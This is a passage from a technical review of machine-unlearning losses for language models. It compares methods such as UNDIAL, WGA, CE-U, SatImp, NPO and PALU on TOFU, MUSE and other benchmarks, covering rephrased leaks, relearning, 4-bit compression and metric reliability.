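When unlearning lowers the probability of "Karachi", whether to 0.31 or to 0.0004, the difference goes to other tokens, and the choice of loss affects which ones. The model may then guess as someone who doesn't know Hina Ameen would, reword the old answer, or produce incoherent text.

### Where the probability goes

Weighted gradient ascent raises the logits of likelier alternatives more, so each step changes the ratio between any two of them:

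new p_i/p_j = old p_i/p_j × exp(ηw(p_i − p_j))

When Lahore has probability 0.06 and Cairo 0.03, one gradient ascent (GA) step of size 1 raises their ratio only from 2 to 2.06, but the ratio keeps growing with repeated steps. The table compares the GA result after Karachi has fallen from 0.90 to 0.10 with UNDIAL's target for g = 4.4, which also gives Karachi 0.10.

| Next token | Before | Weighted gradient ascent | UNDIAL's target |
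|---|---|---|---|
| Karachi | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lahore | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Cairo | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Oslo | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The third column applies to GA, NPO, WGA, SatImp and CE-U. With these losses, Lahore ends up about 8.5 times as likely as Cairo, while UNDIAL's target keeps the ratio at 2.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, claim that GA also leaves these ratios unchanged. They argue that it mainly lowers the target token's logit, so a synonym with probability p_s ends up with p_s/(1 − p_y) once the target's probability reaches zero. For Lahore that would be 0.60. The claim requires all the other logits to change by the same amount, which happens under GA only if the alternatives are equally likely. Otherwise, Lahore's share approaches 1. They object to GA because a synonym takes over, and this problem is worse than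 they say under the full gradient.

The formula derived for GA is CE-U's target. Keeping the ratios between the other tokens' probabilities spreads the probability more widely but doesn't stop the forgotten text from leaking. If the most likely alternative is a synonym for the forgotten word, UNDIAL with g = 4.4 still trains the model to give that synonym more than half the probability.

### Rephrased answers that pass as forgetting

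*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* calls it "spurious unlearning" when a model scores as if it had forgotten a fact but has only reworded it. In one example, a one-billion-parameter Llama model answered before unlearning that Hsiao Yun-Hwa, another of TOFU's invented authors, typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, it answered "She mainly writes in English," although the probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and the word overlap from 1.00 to 0.20.

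Many people would guess English without having read about her, so this answer alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from a question about a novel by another invented author, for which the NPO model still gave the correct title, "The Village That Vanished".

To find out how common such answers are, the researchers had the original model generate many answers to each question and sorted them by probability into the top 20%, the next 40% and the bottom 40%. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated how close each answer was in meaning to the one the model should forget. The most probable answers were the closest in meaning. After unlearning with NPO, the model's answers scored just below that top group and well above those of a model retrained without the forget set, which can also make lucky guesses and is therefore a useful comparison.

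Early in training, both GA and NPO made the likely rephrasings more probable, as the logit formula predicts. GA later broke the model, which ended up answering every question by repeating "always". Under NPO, the rephrasings stayed likely. The paper calls this shift of probability toward likely rephrasings the squeezing effect.

The judge's ratings need some caution because the printed similarity prompt defines 5 as both a success and an identical meaning, which is a failure for unlearning. The paper treats high similarity as a leak in the experiment above but as a good result when comparing its own methods with others. The sample answers are easier to interpret than the ratings in that comparison.

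WGA's samples mix leaked details with invented ones. Its model still described Hsiao as writing in English, and added that her works had been translated into Chinese "to honor her cultural roots". It changed the novel's title to "The Village That Withered" and described the book as based on a real event in Penryn, Cornwall. A third author's novels are set in South Asia. When asked about their setting, the model answered India and made up a "Majumdar Manor".

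### Pushing down the model's own likely answers

The paper's remedy also treats the model's likely answers as text to forget. It has two versions, BS-T for tokens and BS-S for whole sequences ("BS" stands for bootstrapping).

BS-T takes the k likeliest tokens at each position and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Call the result q, and hold it constant with a stop-gradient. The loss puts a weight of 1 − m on the target token and spreads the remaining m over q:

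L_BS-T = (1 − m) log p_y + m Σ_i q_i log p_i

A step of size η changes the logit of an alternative i by η(p_i − m q_i), where GA would raise it by ηp_i. The new term opposes the rise but is usually too small to reverse it. The paper's chosen setting for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was m = 0.2 and k = 10. If ten tokens hold nearly all the probability, q_i is almost equal to p_i, and the logit still rises by 0.8ηp_i. The push on the target token also shrinks to 0.8 of GA's, so at such a position BS-T is GA with a smaller step, and Lahore gains as before. The logits of the alternatives fall only where the top ten tokens together hold less than 20% of the probability.

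Yet the paper reports that BS-T made likely rephrasings steadily less probable and beat GradDiff, which is the same method with m = 0. The smaller step can hardly explain the gain, since the search over GradDiff's retain weight covered a much wider range. The paper mentions an optional temperature that would flatten q, which could matter, but the formula alone doesn't explain the gain.

BS-S targets rephrasings more directly. It samples several answers from the model for each forget-set question and adds them to the forget set, so "She mainly writes in English" would become text to forget. For the same Llama model, the researchers used four samples per question and gave them 60% of the weight in the loss.

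These are the TOFU results for that model, all with a retain term. The forgetting score combines extraction strength, exact memorization, the probability of a paraphrased answer and the truth ratio. The utility score combines model utility (MU) with a classifier's fluency score. Higher is better for both.

| Method | Forgetting, 5% task | Utility, 5% task | Forgetting, 10% task | Utility, 10% task |
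|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Retrained | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| GradDiff | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| WGA | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| BS-T | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| BS-S | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

WGA forgets less than NPO here, but it forgot more in Wang and colleagues' tests, as measured by extraction strength. One explanation is that WGA stops a model from reciting an answer but leaves a paraphrase fairly likely. Tuning may also have contributed, because the researchers picked settings that balanced forgetting against utility. BS-S clearly beats NPO on the 5% task but only barely on the 10% task. NPO matches the retrained model's forgetting score on the 10% task, so that score evidently misses much of the rephrasing that the paper addresses.

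On MUSE's news articles, WGA lowered the score for knowledge of the forgotten articles from 0.64 to only 0.57. NPO and BS-S both lowered it to 0.33, close to the retrained model's 0.32, and all three methods kept about the same amount of other knowledge. WGA had overshot on these articles in Yang and colleagues' runs, so its result depends heavily on the settings. On the Harry Potter books, WGA and both versions of the remedy removed everything the benchmark measures, but the score on the retained material fell from 0.69 to 0.25 with WGA and to 0.39 with BS-S. BS-S also did better on WMDP, where it scored slightly lower than WGA on the hazardous questions and had an MMLU accuracy of 0.54, compared with WGA's 0.48.

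Sampled answers can supplement other losses. Adding them to WGA raised its forgetting score on the 10% TOFU task from 0.41 to 0.44 and its utility from 0.70 to 0.71, a modest gain for the extra compute. BS-T takes about as long to train as WGA, but BS-S has to generate text during training, and its memory use grows with the number of samples. More than five samples per question would not fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU. The mixing weights also need retuning for each model and dataset.

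### Flattening the alternatives

Zhai and colleagues try to make all the alternatives to the forgotten text equally likely. Their method, PALU (prefix-aware localized unlearning), first uses a language model to mark the sensitive spans in each answer, such as "Karachi" in "Hina Ameen was born in Karachi". PALU then acts only on the first three tokens of each span, because a model that starts a name differently is unlikely to return to the original.

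At those positions, PALU takes the 5,000 tokens that the reference model considers likeliest and pulls their logits towards a common value c:

L = (1/5000) Σ_i (z_i − c)²

The value of c is the current model's average logit over the whole vocabulary. If the loss reached zero, no token in the group could have a probability above 1/5,000, and a synonym would be no more likely than an unrelated word. On ordinary tokens, a KL term keeps the model close to its original predictions. The rest of each sensitive span has no loss applied to it.

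On the 5% TOFU task, PALU left Llama-2-7B with a forget quality (FQ) of 0.71 and a model utility (MU) of 0.624, compared with 0.63 and 0.592 for NPO. MU was 0.628 before unlearning. Both FQ values pass easily, so PALU's advantage is in utility. Fluency fell from 0.86 to 0.81 with both methods. PALU reduced utility more on Llama-2-13B, where MU fell from 0.609 to 0.572. On the MUSE news articles, PALU lowered knowledge of the forget set from 0.64 to 0.44, still well above the retrained model's 0.33. It also lowered knowledge of the retain set from 0.56 to 0.47.

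The choice of tokens made a large difference. Applying the loss to three random tokens gave a forget quality (FQ) of only 0.11. When Zhai and colleagues applied it to a single logit instead of 5,000, model utility (MU) dropped to about 0.0001. They attribute this drop to probability moving to synonyms. That is probably not the cause, because replacing a fact with a synonym shouldn't destroy a model's general knowledge.

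PALU needs a frozen reference model and someone to check the marked spans. The automatic marking was more than 98% accurate, and Zhai and colleagues corrected the remaining errors by hand. They also claim that PALU uses less compute, because its forget loss covers 5,000 logits instead of the full vocabulary. The reduction is probably small, because nearly three-quarters of the tokens in TOFU's forget-set answers are ordinary ones, where the KL term still uses every logit, and most of a training step's compute goes into the layers below the logits.

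### Mixing in safe answers

Smoothed gradient ascent (SGA), the method in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, pairs each forget-set answer with three safe answers the model can give instead. On TOFU, these are the most similar answers from the retain set, or "I don't know" if nothing is similar enough. For the other benchmarks, GPT-4o-mini generates them.

Ordinary label smoothing takes a little weight from the correct label and shares it among all the labels. The generalized version also allows a negative smoothing rate r, which takes weight from the other labels and adds it to the correct one. SGA applies this to the K = 4 answers and reverses the signs, as GA does:

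weight on the forget-set answer = −(1 − 3r/4)

weight on each safe answer = −r/4

Training makes an answer more likely if its weight is positive and less likely if its weight is negative. With r = 0, the loss is the same as GA. With r = −0.8, the weights are −1.6 on the forget-set answer and +0.2 on each safe answer. A positive r makes training push the safe answers down too, which defeats their purpose.

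The four weights always add up to −1, so the negative weight on the forget-set answer is larger in magnitude than all the learning weights combined, however negative r is. Learning safe answers can steer GA, but the loss still has no lower bound.

The results are consistent with that. After unlearning Harry Potter, the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model had a perplexity of about 10⁷¹ under GA. SGA's best setting reduced this to 670,000, but the model was still unusable, since its original perplexity was 16. Llama-2-7B did better. Its perplexity rose from 9 to 11 under SGA's best setting, compared with 47 under GA. On the MUSE news articles, SGA reduced the score for retained knowledge from 55.2 to 1.95. The paper counts this as a success because the benchmark requires only a score above zero.

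SGA did best on the 1% TOFU task. With safe answers from the retain set, Llama-2-7B never exceeded the FQ of 0.007 that GA reached. With answers from GPT-4o-mini, it reached 0.27 and kept nearly all its utility. The best r varied with the model and the source of the safe answers, so a developer has to search for it again when either changes. Training also has to process four answers for every answer to be forgotten.

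Some of the safe answers contain what the model is meant to forget. Two of the three printed examples for Harry Potter explain that Harry was famous for surviving Voldemort's attack, and the model learns them when r is negative. Training on other safe answers would teach the model to make things up. The TOFU prompt lets GPT-4o-mini "invent neutral, harmless details", and the news prompt requires entirely fictional stories, such as one about a ferry disaster in a country called Eldoria.

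### Invented facts, evasions and gibberish

Removing a fact doesn't train a model to detect that it is missing. The BS-T model's output for the question about Hsiao's language was "the Taiwanese dialect", a made-up answer that the paper presents as a success. Its answer about another author's translations, that her books are available in many languages, was vague but still true. The BS-S model's answer about Hsiao's language broke down into strings of hyphenated words. The PALU model's output included a made-up novelist called Bart Popov and described one author's father as "a everybody's friend".

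*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that false answers are acceptable under TOFU's standard, because a model that never saw the facts may also give false answers. Zhai and colleagues' samples support this. For one TOFU author, whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer, the retrained model answered makeup artist and meteorologist, and the NPO model answered bus driver and doctor.

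The retrained model is a poor guide to good behaviour, though. In *Confess What You Know* (2026), it answered a question about Hsiao with meaningless repetition, while a model trained with one unlearning method invented a different personal attribute for her and a model trained with another said it was uncertain. By the standard of influence removal, the repetition would be the best answer, although it is the least useful. Invented facts about TOFU's fictitious authors harm nobody, but a real person who asks a company to remove their medical history is unlikely to be satisfied if the model makes up another one.

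Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) reject the defence in *Unlearners Can Lie*. They argue that a plausible substitute misleads a user more than an admission of uncertainty does, and they measure how often a model refuses or expresses uncertainty when asked about forgotten material. If it does either, they ask again, because a refusal is unreliable if the model answers on the second try.

None of the nine methods met the standard. RMU, which scrambles internal representations, produced a made-up description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, and NPO repeated abnormal tokens. A model trained to say "I don't know" often refused to answer but still did well on multiple-choice questions about the same subject, so the training had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

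Multiple-choice tests can also make a broken model look honest. When Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, some models trained with GA-based methods chose it often, but they chose the fifth option about as often when it read "I like the weather in California". When the researchers shuffled the options, the preference for that answer fell to near chance.

Gu and colleagues tested GA, NPO and SimNPO but not UNDIAL, WGA, CE-U or SatImp. Zhai and colleagues cite SatImp without testing it, and the comparisons for SGA include none of the four. A fair test of the four would need to score recall, plausible falsehoods and incoherence separately, as *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) does. For WGA, *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* provides sample answers and a fluency score merged into utility, but does not count invented facts. The evidence for UNDIAL is Dong and colleagues'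 fluency scores on GPT-Neo, and the evidence for CE-U is the few answers Yang printed.

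## Tests by other researchers: rankings, relearning and compression

People who propose an unlearning loss also choose the benchmark, settings and competing methods used to test it. Other researchers have since run all four losses, mostly as baselines for their own methods. These researchers have little reason to favour any of the four or to tune them well.

### OpenUnlearning's ranking

Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on the 10% TOFU task with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, allowing 27 tuning trials for each. UNDIAL ranked third. Their software includes WGA, CE-U and SatImp, but they left these three out of the ranking.

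| Method | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
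| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| "I don't know" with DPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

AltPO, which some of the same researchers developed, trains the model to give plausible alternative facts. A higher memorization score means less of the forgotten material remains. The privacy score measures how closely the results of four membership attacks on the unlearned model match those on a retrained one. Utility combines model utility (MU) with the fluency of the model's answers about the forgotten authors, relative to the original model.

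The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. For UNDIAL that is

3 / (1/0.27 + 1/0.48 + 1/0.78) = 0.42

One very low score dominates a harmonic mean. NPO's privacy score of 0.06 adds about 17 to the denominator, while its other two scores together add 3. With an ordinary average, GradDiff would score 0.59, NPO 0.52 and UNDIAL 0.51.

GradDiff scores only 0.003 on privacy because it forgets too much, and an attacker can spot text with an abnormally low probability as easily as memorized text. UNDIAL errs slightly in the other direction, forgetting a little less than the retrained model.

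Dorna and colleagues chose each method's best run by memorization and utility alone, which favoured runs that forget as much as possible. This may also have lowered NPO's score, since a milder NPO run might have done much better on privacy. They acknowledge that the selection rule can change the ranking considerably.

Their appendix ranks the same runs without the privacy score. GradDiff moves from last place to first, and UNDIAL drops from third to seventh. The appendix lists the retrained model at 0.58, which is its three-part score with privacy included. Without privacy it would score 0.47, behind six of the eight methods. This ranking therefore suits full removal, while the main one is closer to influence removal.

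UNDIAL's main selling point is that it preserves the model's other abilities, so its utility of 0.78 is disappointing under either ranking. Only RMU scored lower. *EvoMU* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that UNDIAL forgot too much on the 10% TOFU task and lost a lot of utility. Dorna and colleagues found that it forgot slightly too little on the same task, so the settings evidently matter a great deal.

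UNDIAL's privacy also looks worse in a study by Yin and colleagues, who ran five membership attacks after unlearning the same 10% of TOFU from a model of the same size. The attacks had an average AUC of 0.94 on the UNDIAL model and 0.72 on the NPO model. AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is guessing. None of their 14 baselines passed the forget quality (FQ) test, and the best FQ was about 0.001.

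### How far to trust the metrics

Dorna and colleagues also tested the metrics themselves. They trained 30 models that knew the facts in the forget set and 30 that did not. The first group learned the facts from the original questions and answers, from paraphrased answers or from long biographies. The second group trained on the retain set alone, or on the retain set plus either wrong answers to the same questions or biographies of real celebrities. Learning rates and training lengths varied within each group. A faithful metric should score the models that knew the facts higher, however they learned them.

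They then took about 400 unlearned models and discarded any that had lost more than 20% of their utility or still seemed to know the material. For the relearning test, they trained both the remaining models and retrained models on the forget set for one epoch. If a metric rises faster in the unlearned models, it probably missed knowledge that was still there. For the compression test, they reduced the models to 4-bit precision. This adds no information, so a rise would again suggest that the metric had missed remaining knowledge.

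| Metric | Faithfulness | Compression | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength (ES) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Membership attack based on loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

ES ranked first among the 12 metrics because it scored fairly well on all three tests. However, its relearning score of 0.68 means many models with a low ES relearned the text faster than a model learning it for the first time. The paraphrase metric hardly had this problem, but it was much worse at distinguishing models that had learned the facts from those that hadn't.

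The compression score for ES may also be too high, because the test penalizes a metric only when it rises after compression. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) retested 20 metrics on 150 unlearned models and found that ES and word overlap fell in many of them after 4-bit compression. This is probably because compression makes exact recitation harder, whether or not the facts remain in the model.

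WGA and SatImp are well regarded mostly because of their ES scores. ES is the best single choice among these metrics, as Wang and colleagues' earlier study also concluded. But Dorna and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that it covers every aspect of unlearning, and it can't detect over-unlearning. Their 400 models include some unlearned with UNDIAL but none with WGA or SatImp, so ES could be more or less reliable for those two methods.

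The case for CE-U depends on FQ, which was not among the 12 metrics. The study did test a slightly different form of the truth ratio that FQ relies on, and it was the most faithful metric but one of the weakest under relearning. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) ran similar tests on models that take images as well as text, and included the gap between distributions that FQ converts into a p-value. The gap separated models with and without the knowledge almost perfectly (0.99) but scored 0.73 under relearning. FQ is therefore a reasonable way to detect remaining knowledge. That helps CE-U little, because most of its usable models failed FQ, and the only one that clearly passed did so on a task with just 40 questions.

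### All four losses under the same conditions

Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) made the only broad comparison of the four losses, in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*. Their own method doesn't change the model's weights, but redirects its activations when a question concerns forgotten material. They ran their baselines on three sizes of Llama and averaged the results over five random seeds. They used the settings released in Dorna and colleagues' software, with a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method.

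These are the forgetting scores on the 1% TOFU task. They combine the same four metrics as the memorization score above, but the two papers' numbers aren't comparable, since the retrained model scores about 0.6 on this measure and 0.31 on the earlier one.

| Method | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Retrained | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
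| UNDIAL | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| WGA | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| SatImp | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| CE-U | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| NPO | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

CE-U did best of the four here. It came close to the retrained model at every size and kept nearly all its utility. On the largest model, its combined score for forgetting and utility was 0.62, the highest of the methods that change the model's weights, but its answers about the forgotten authors were less fluent than those from the other three losses.

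The differences between CE-U and SatImp are consistent with their gradients. Larger models memorize the answers more thoroughly, as the first row shows. CE-U's gradient is largest on tokens the model predicts confidently, so model size doesn't affect how well it forgets. SatImp's gradient on these tokens is very small at first, and its forgetting score halves between the smallest and the largest model. SatImp also had little time to overcome its slow start, because with 40 answers and batches of 32, even ten epochs allow only about 20 updates.

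UNDIAL's failure on the three-billion-parameter model is harder to explain, since it worked on the next smaller and next larger models. Turani and colleagues trained for five epochs in some configurations and ten in others, and a shorter run may explain the failure. They also used the lowest learning rate that Dorna and colleagues tried for UNDIAL. Vasilev and colleagues had found that UNDIAL at that rate failed to remove most of the news it was meant to forget.

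The ranking changes on the 5% task. In the next table, the combined score is the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. Fluency is a classifier's estimate that the model's answers to the forget-set questions are not gibberish.

| Method | Combined, 3 billion | Fluency, 3 billion | Combined, 8 billion | Fluency, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| UNDIAL | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
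| WGA | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| SatImp | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| CE-U | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| NPO | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.91 |

UNDIAL now has the best results of the four, while CE-U ruins the model, as it did with the smallest one. This may be partly because the learning rate was five times the one Yang chose for this task with Llama-2-7B. Still, the result confirms how sensitive CE-U is, since the same setting gave excellent results in a two-author paper and a useless model in a ten-author one.

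Turani and colleagues count any fluency below 0.5 as a collapse, and WGA scored 0.18 on the largest model. But the model kept its full utility of 0.64, so it was not ruined in general, though it produced gibberish when asked about the forgotten authors. A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge might accept that, but responding to a person's name with gibberish does not hide that person from the model's users.

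All four losses failed the FQ test with the three-billion-parameter model, even on the 1% task, which is the easiest to pass. On that task, UNDIAL's FQ was 0.007 with both this model and the smallest one.

Turani and colleagues extended the comparison to two Gemma 4 and two Qwen 3.5 models. Among the usable baselines, UNDIAL had the best combined score in six of the eight model and task combinations, and SatImp did in the other two, both on the smaller Qwen model. This is the strongest independent evidence for UNDIAL, but its forgetting score on the 5% task with the larger Gemma model was only 0.37, compared with 0.60 for a retrained model.

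### Ten requests in a row

Dong and colleagues said UNDIAL can handle successive deletion requests, but their test of four requests measured only what the model kept. Turani and colleagues split the 5% TOFU task into ten requests of 20 questions each and measured both forgetting and utility.

On the one-billion-parameter model, GA, GradDiff and DPO all had a combined score of zero by the tenth request. UNDIAL did not collapse, but its combined score was only 0.37 after six requests and 0.31 after ten, with a fluency of 0.73. SatImp scored 0.55 after six requests and 0.52 after ten. Its score after ten requests was the highest of the eight weight-changing methods in the test, and not far below the 0.57 it achieved when it removed all ten authors at once. However, its fluency fell from 0.84 to 0.67 over the last four requests, so it might have collapsed after a few more.

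The published results for this test don't include WGA or CE-U, and those for the three-billion-parameter model include none of the four losses.

### A benchmark with images

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published a benchmark comparing ten methods on models that answer questions about pictures of people. UNDIAL is the only one of the four losses it includes. The task was to forget 10% of a set of personal profiles, and UNDIAL again had 27 combinations of settings.

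| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.622 |
| Retrained | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.638 |
| GradDiff | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.647 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 | 0.647 |
| UNDIAL | 0.722 | 0.454 | 0.745 | 0.640 |
| NPO | 0.749 | 0.382 | 0.757 | 0.630 |

MIP-Editor edits selected paths through the network. The overall score is an ordinary average, and UNDIAL's third place means very little because leaving the model unchanged scores 0.622, only 0.018 less. Chen and colleagues also selected each method's best run on the same data they report, and they warn against reading much into small differences.

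UNDIAL's score for forgetting improved mainly because the correct answers became less probable, but when the model had to answer, it often did better on the forgotten profiles than before unlearning. On the forget set, its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 38.8% to 42.4%, and the overlap between its written answers and the correct ones rose from 0.242 to 0.252. Only its fill-in-the-blank accuracy fell, from 13.5% to 9.4%. The same pattern appeared on a second set of questions about the same people.

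The benchmark may be partly responsible. A model that never saw the forgotten profiles scored 36.7% on the multiple-choice questions, almost as much as the model trained on them. If the original model learned so little about these people, no method had much to remove. UNDIAL had the highest utility of the ten methods, higher even than the original model's. This is probably because Chen and colleagues added a retain term to UNDIAL, which trains the model further on the material it should keep.

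### Relearning

An unlearned model may give wrong answers but still hold most of the knowledge needed to give correct ones. A standard test is to train it briefly on some of the material it was meant to forget, then ask about the rest. If it can now answer those questions correctly, unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge.

Yin and colleagues tested relearning for 14 methods, including UNDIAL, on the 10% TOFU task. They trained each unlearned model on 20 of the forgotten examples and measured word overlap on the rest.

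| Method | MU before relearning | Overlap after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.574 | 0.381 |
| NPO | 0.300 | 0.348 |
| SimNPO | 0.594 | 0.458 |
| RMU | 0.571 | 0.471 |
| GradDiff | 0.470 | 0.429 |

After relearning, only NPO and four of its variants had less overlap than UNDIAL, and all five had an MU of 0.34 or lower before relearning. Among the seven methods that kept an MU of at least 0.5, UNDIAL let the least unlearned material return. This was still true when Yin and colleagues retrained all the weights instead of a small set of added ones.

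This is a good result for UNDIAL, but it isn't clear how many facts the score of 0.381 represents, because Llama-2-7B gets 0.36 before it has learned anything about the authors. Twenty examples are enough to teach a model the style of the answers. The published table has no retrained model that went through the same relearning, so it doesn't show how much of the score comes from recovered facts and how much from recovered phrasing. UNDIAL had also forgotten less than NPO before relearning, with an average of 0.505 on four measures of remaining knowledge, against 0.296 for NPO.

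Yin and colleagues explain relearning through the margin, the gap in log-probability between the correct token and its strongest competitor. They measure it where the model is least certain in each answer. In 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size, the correct token kept a better position after unlearning than it had in a retrained model. The less a method lowered the margin, the more text the model tended to recover.

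They attribute this to the retain loss. The forget and retain sets share many phrases, so training on the retain set raises the probability of some tokens that the forget loss is meant to suppress. If the forget loss fades as a token becomes unlikely, the retain loss eventually keeps that token's probability above its level in a retrained model.

The push that WGA, CE-U and SatImp exert on a token's logit also fades to zero as the token's probability does. The theory suggests that all three would leave a model similarly open to relearning when a developer adds a retain loss. This is only a prediction, because Yin and colleagues tested none of them. This part of the argument doesn't apply to UNDIAL, because its target is fixed, but its margin also stayed too high.

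They also propose repairing the models with a short second round of training that keeps pushing the margin down. This reduced UNDIAL's overlap after relearning from 0.381 to 0.282, a smaller drop than the average across all 14 methods, which fell from 0.41 to 0.18. The repair failed to bring the margin down to the retrained model's level in 4 of 70 cases, all of them UNDIAL models. It also reduces utility a lot with nearly every method.

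Only one relevant experiment includes WGA. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) attacked models unlearned with several methods, including a WGA model that had an ES of 0.05 on the 10% TOFU task, and found relearning much more damaging than attacks that only change the prompt. This finding is about the attacks in general and doesn't establish whether WGA resists them better or worse than UNDIAL. CE-U and SatImp appear to have no published relearning results.

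UNDIAL scored poorly in a relearning test on images. Chen and colleagues measured forgetting again after further training on related material, and UNDIAL's score fell from about 0.774, by the same formula, to 0.722, the second lowest of ten methods. But the model that had never unlearned anything scored 0.759 after the same training, which is another sign that this benchmark can hardly distinguish models that have forgotten from those that haven't.

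### Compression to 4 bits

Before releasing a model, developers often compress it by storing each weight with fewer bits. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values within each block, so rounding to the nearest value may erase a small change made during unlearning. This can restore some of the forgotten text without anyone trying to recover it.

*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) describes this problem for standard methods on Llama-2-7B. Most of the unlearned models got worse on all measures at 4 bits, while 8-bit versions stayed close to the originals. Plain GA was an exception. It still showed almost complete forgetting at 4 bits, but it had changed the model so much that little else survived. These results don't cover any of the four losses, but they suggest that the small updates that protect utility are also the ones rounding is most likely to erase.

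Turani and colleagues compressed their strongest baselines to 8 and 4 bits and ranked UNDIAL second under compression, behind their own method. On the two smaller models, UNDIAL led to more forgetting than their method but up to 0.06 lower utility. They don't discuss WGA, CE-U or SatImp individually in these tests.

In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, UNDIAL's forgetting score fell only from about 0.774 to 0.759 after compression to 4 bits. The untouched model's score also fell, from about 0.783 to 0.752, so the UNDIAL result is weak evidence of durability. The evidence from text models is better but comes from a single study.

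SatImp and WGA might be more vulnerable to rounding than CE-U because their gradients on the logits fade so early. However, the optimizer rescales small gradients, so a small gradient on the logits doesn't necessarily mean a small change in the weights, and only a test could show whether the methods differ in this way.

### Paraphrased questions and repeated sampling

TOFU normally tests a model on the same questions that it saw during unlearning. A model could learn to fail on those exact words and still answer when the question is reworded. Dorna and colleagues therefore used paraphrased questions in their ranking, so UNDIAL's memorization score of 0.27 comes from this harder test. They didn't report its score on the original wording.

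For the other three losses, the evidence concerns paraphrased answers. Turani and colleagues' forgetting score includes the probability the model gives to a reworded correct answer, so it can detect a model that has unlearned only one phrasing of a fact. This is a risk with losses that act on exact tokens. The score doesn't measure the effect of rewording the question, which Turani and colleagues tested only on their own method.

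Chen and colleagues tried a visual version of the same idea, replacing each picture with a different one that supports the same answer. The UNDIAL model revealed the forgotten answer 17% of the time, compared with 31% for the untouched model. But when they removed the picture and asked in text alone, both models scored 0.574. Unlearning from pictures and questions together seems to have left the answers just as accessible through text alone.

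Repeated sampling is the largest gap. Extraction strength and word overlap usually depend on the model's single most probable answer, whereas chatbots choose partly at random and a user can ask the same question many times. If the forgotten answer has probability p on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In the example where UNDIAL with g = 3 leaves "Karachi" with a probability of 0.31, ten tries would have a 98% chance of producing it at least once. With g = 10, the probability per try is 0.0004, and a thousand tries would have only about a one-in-three chance. WGA and SatImp with a large exponent could have the same problem as UNDIAL with a small g, since their push can fade while the answer is still fairly likely.

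None of these studies sampled many answers from a model unlearned with UNDIAL, WGA, CE-U or SatImp and counted how often the forgotten fact appeared. This test would not require a retrained model or access to the weights.
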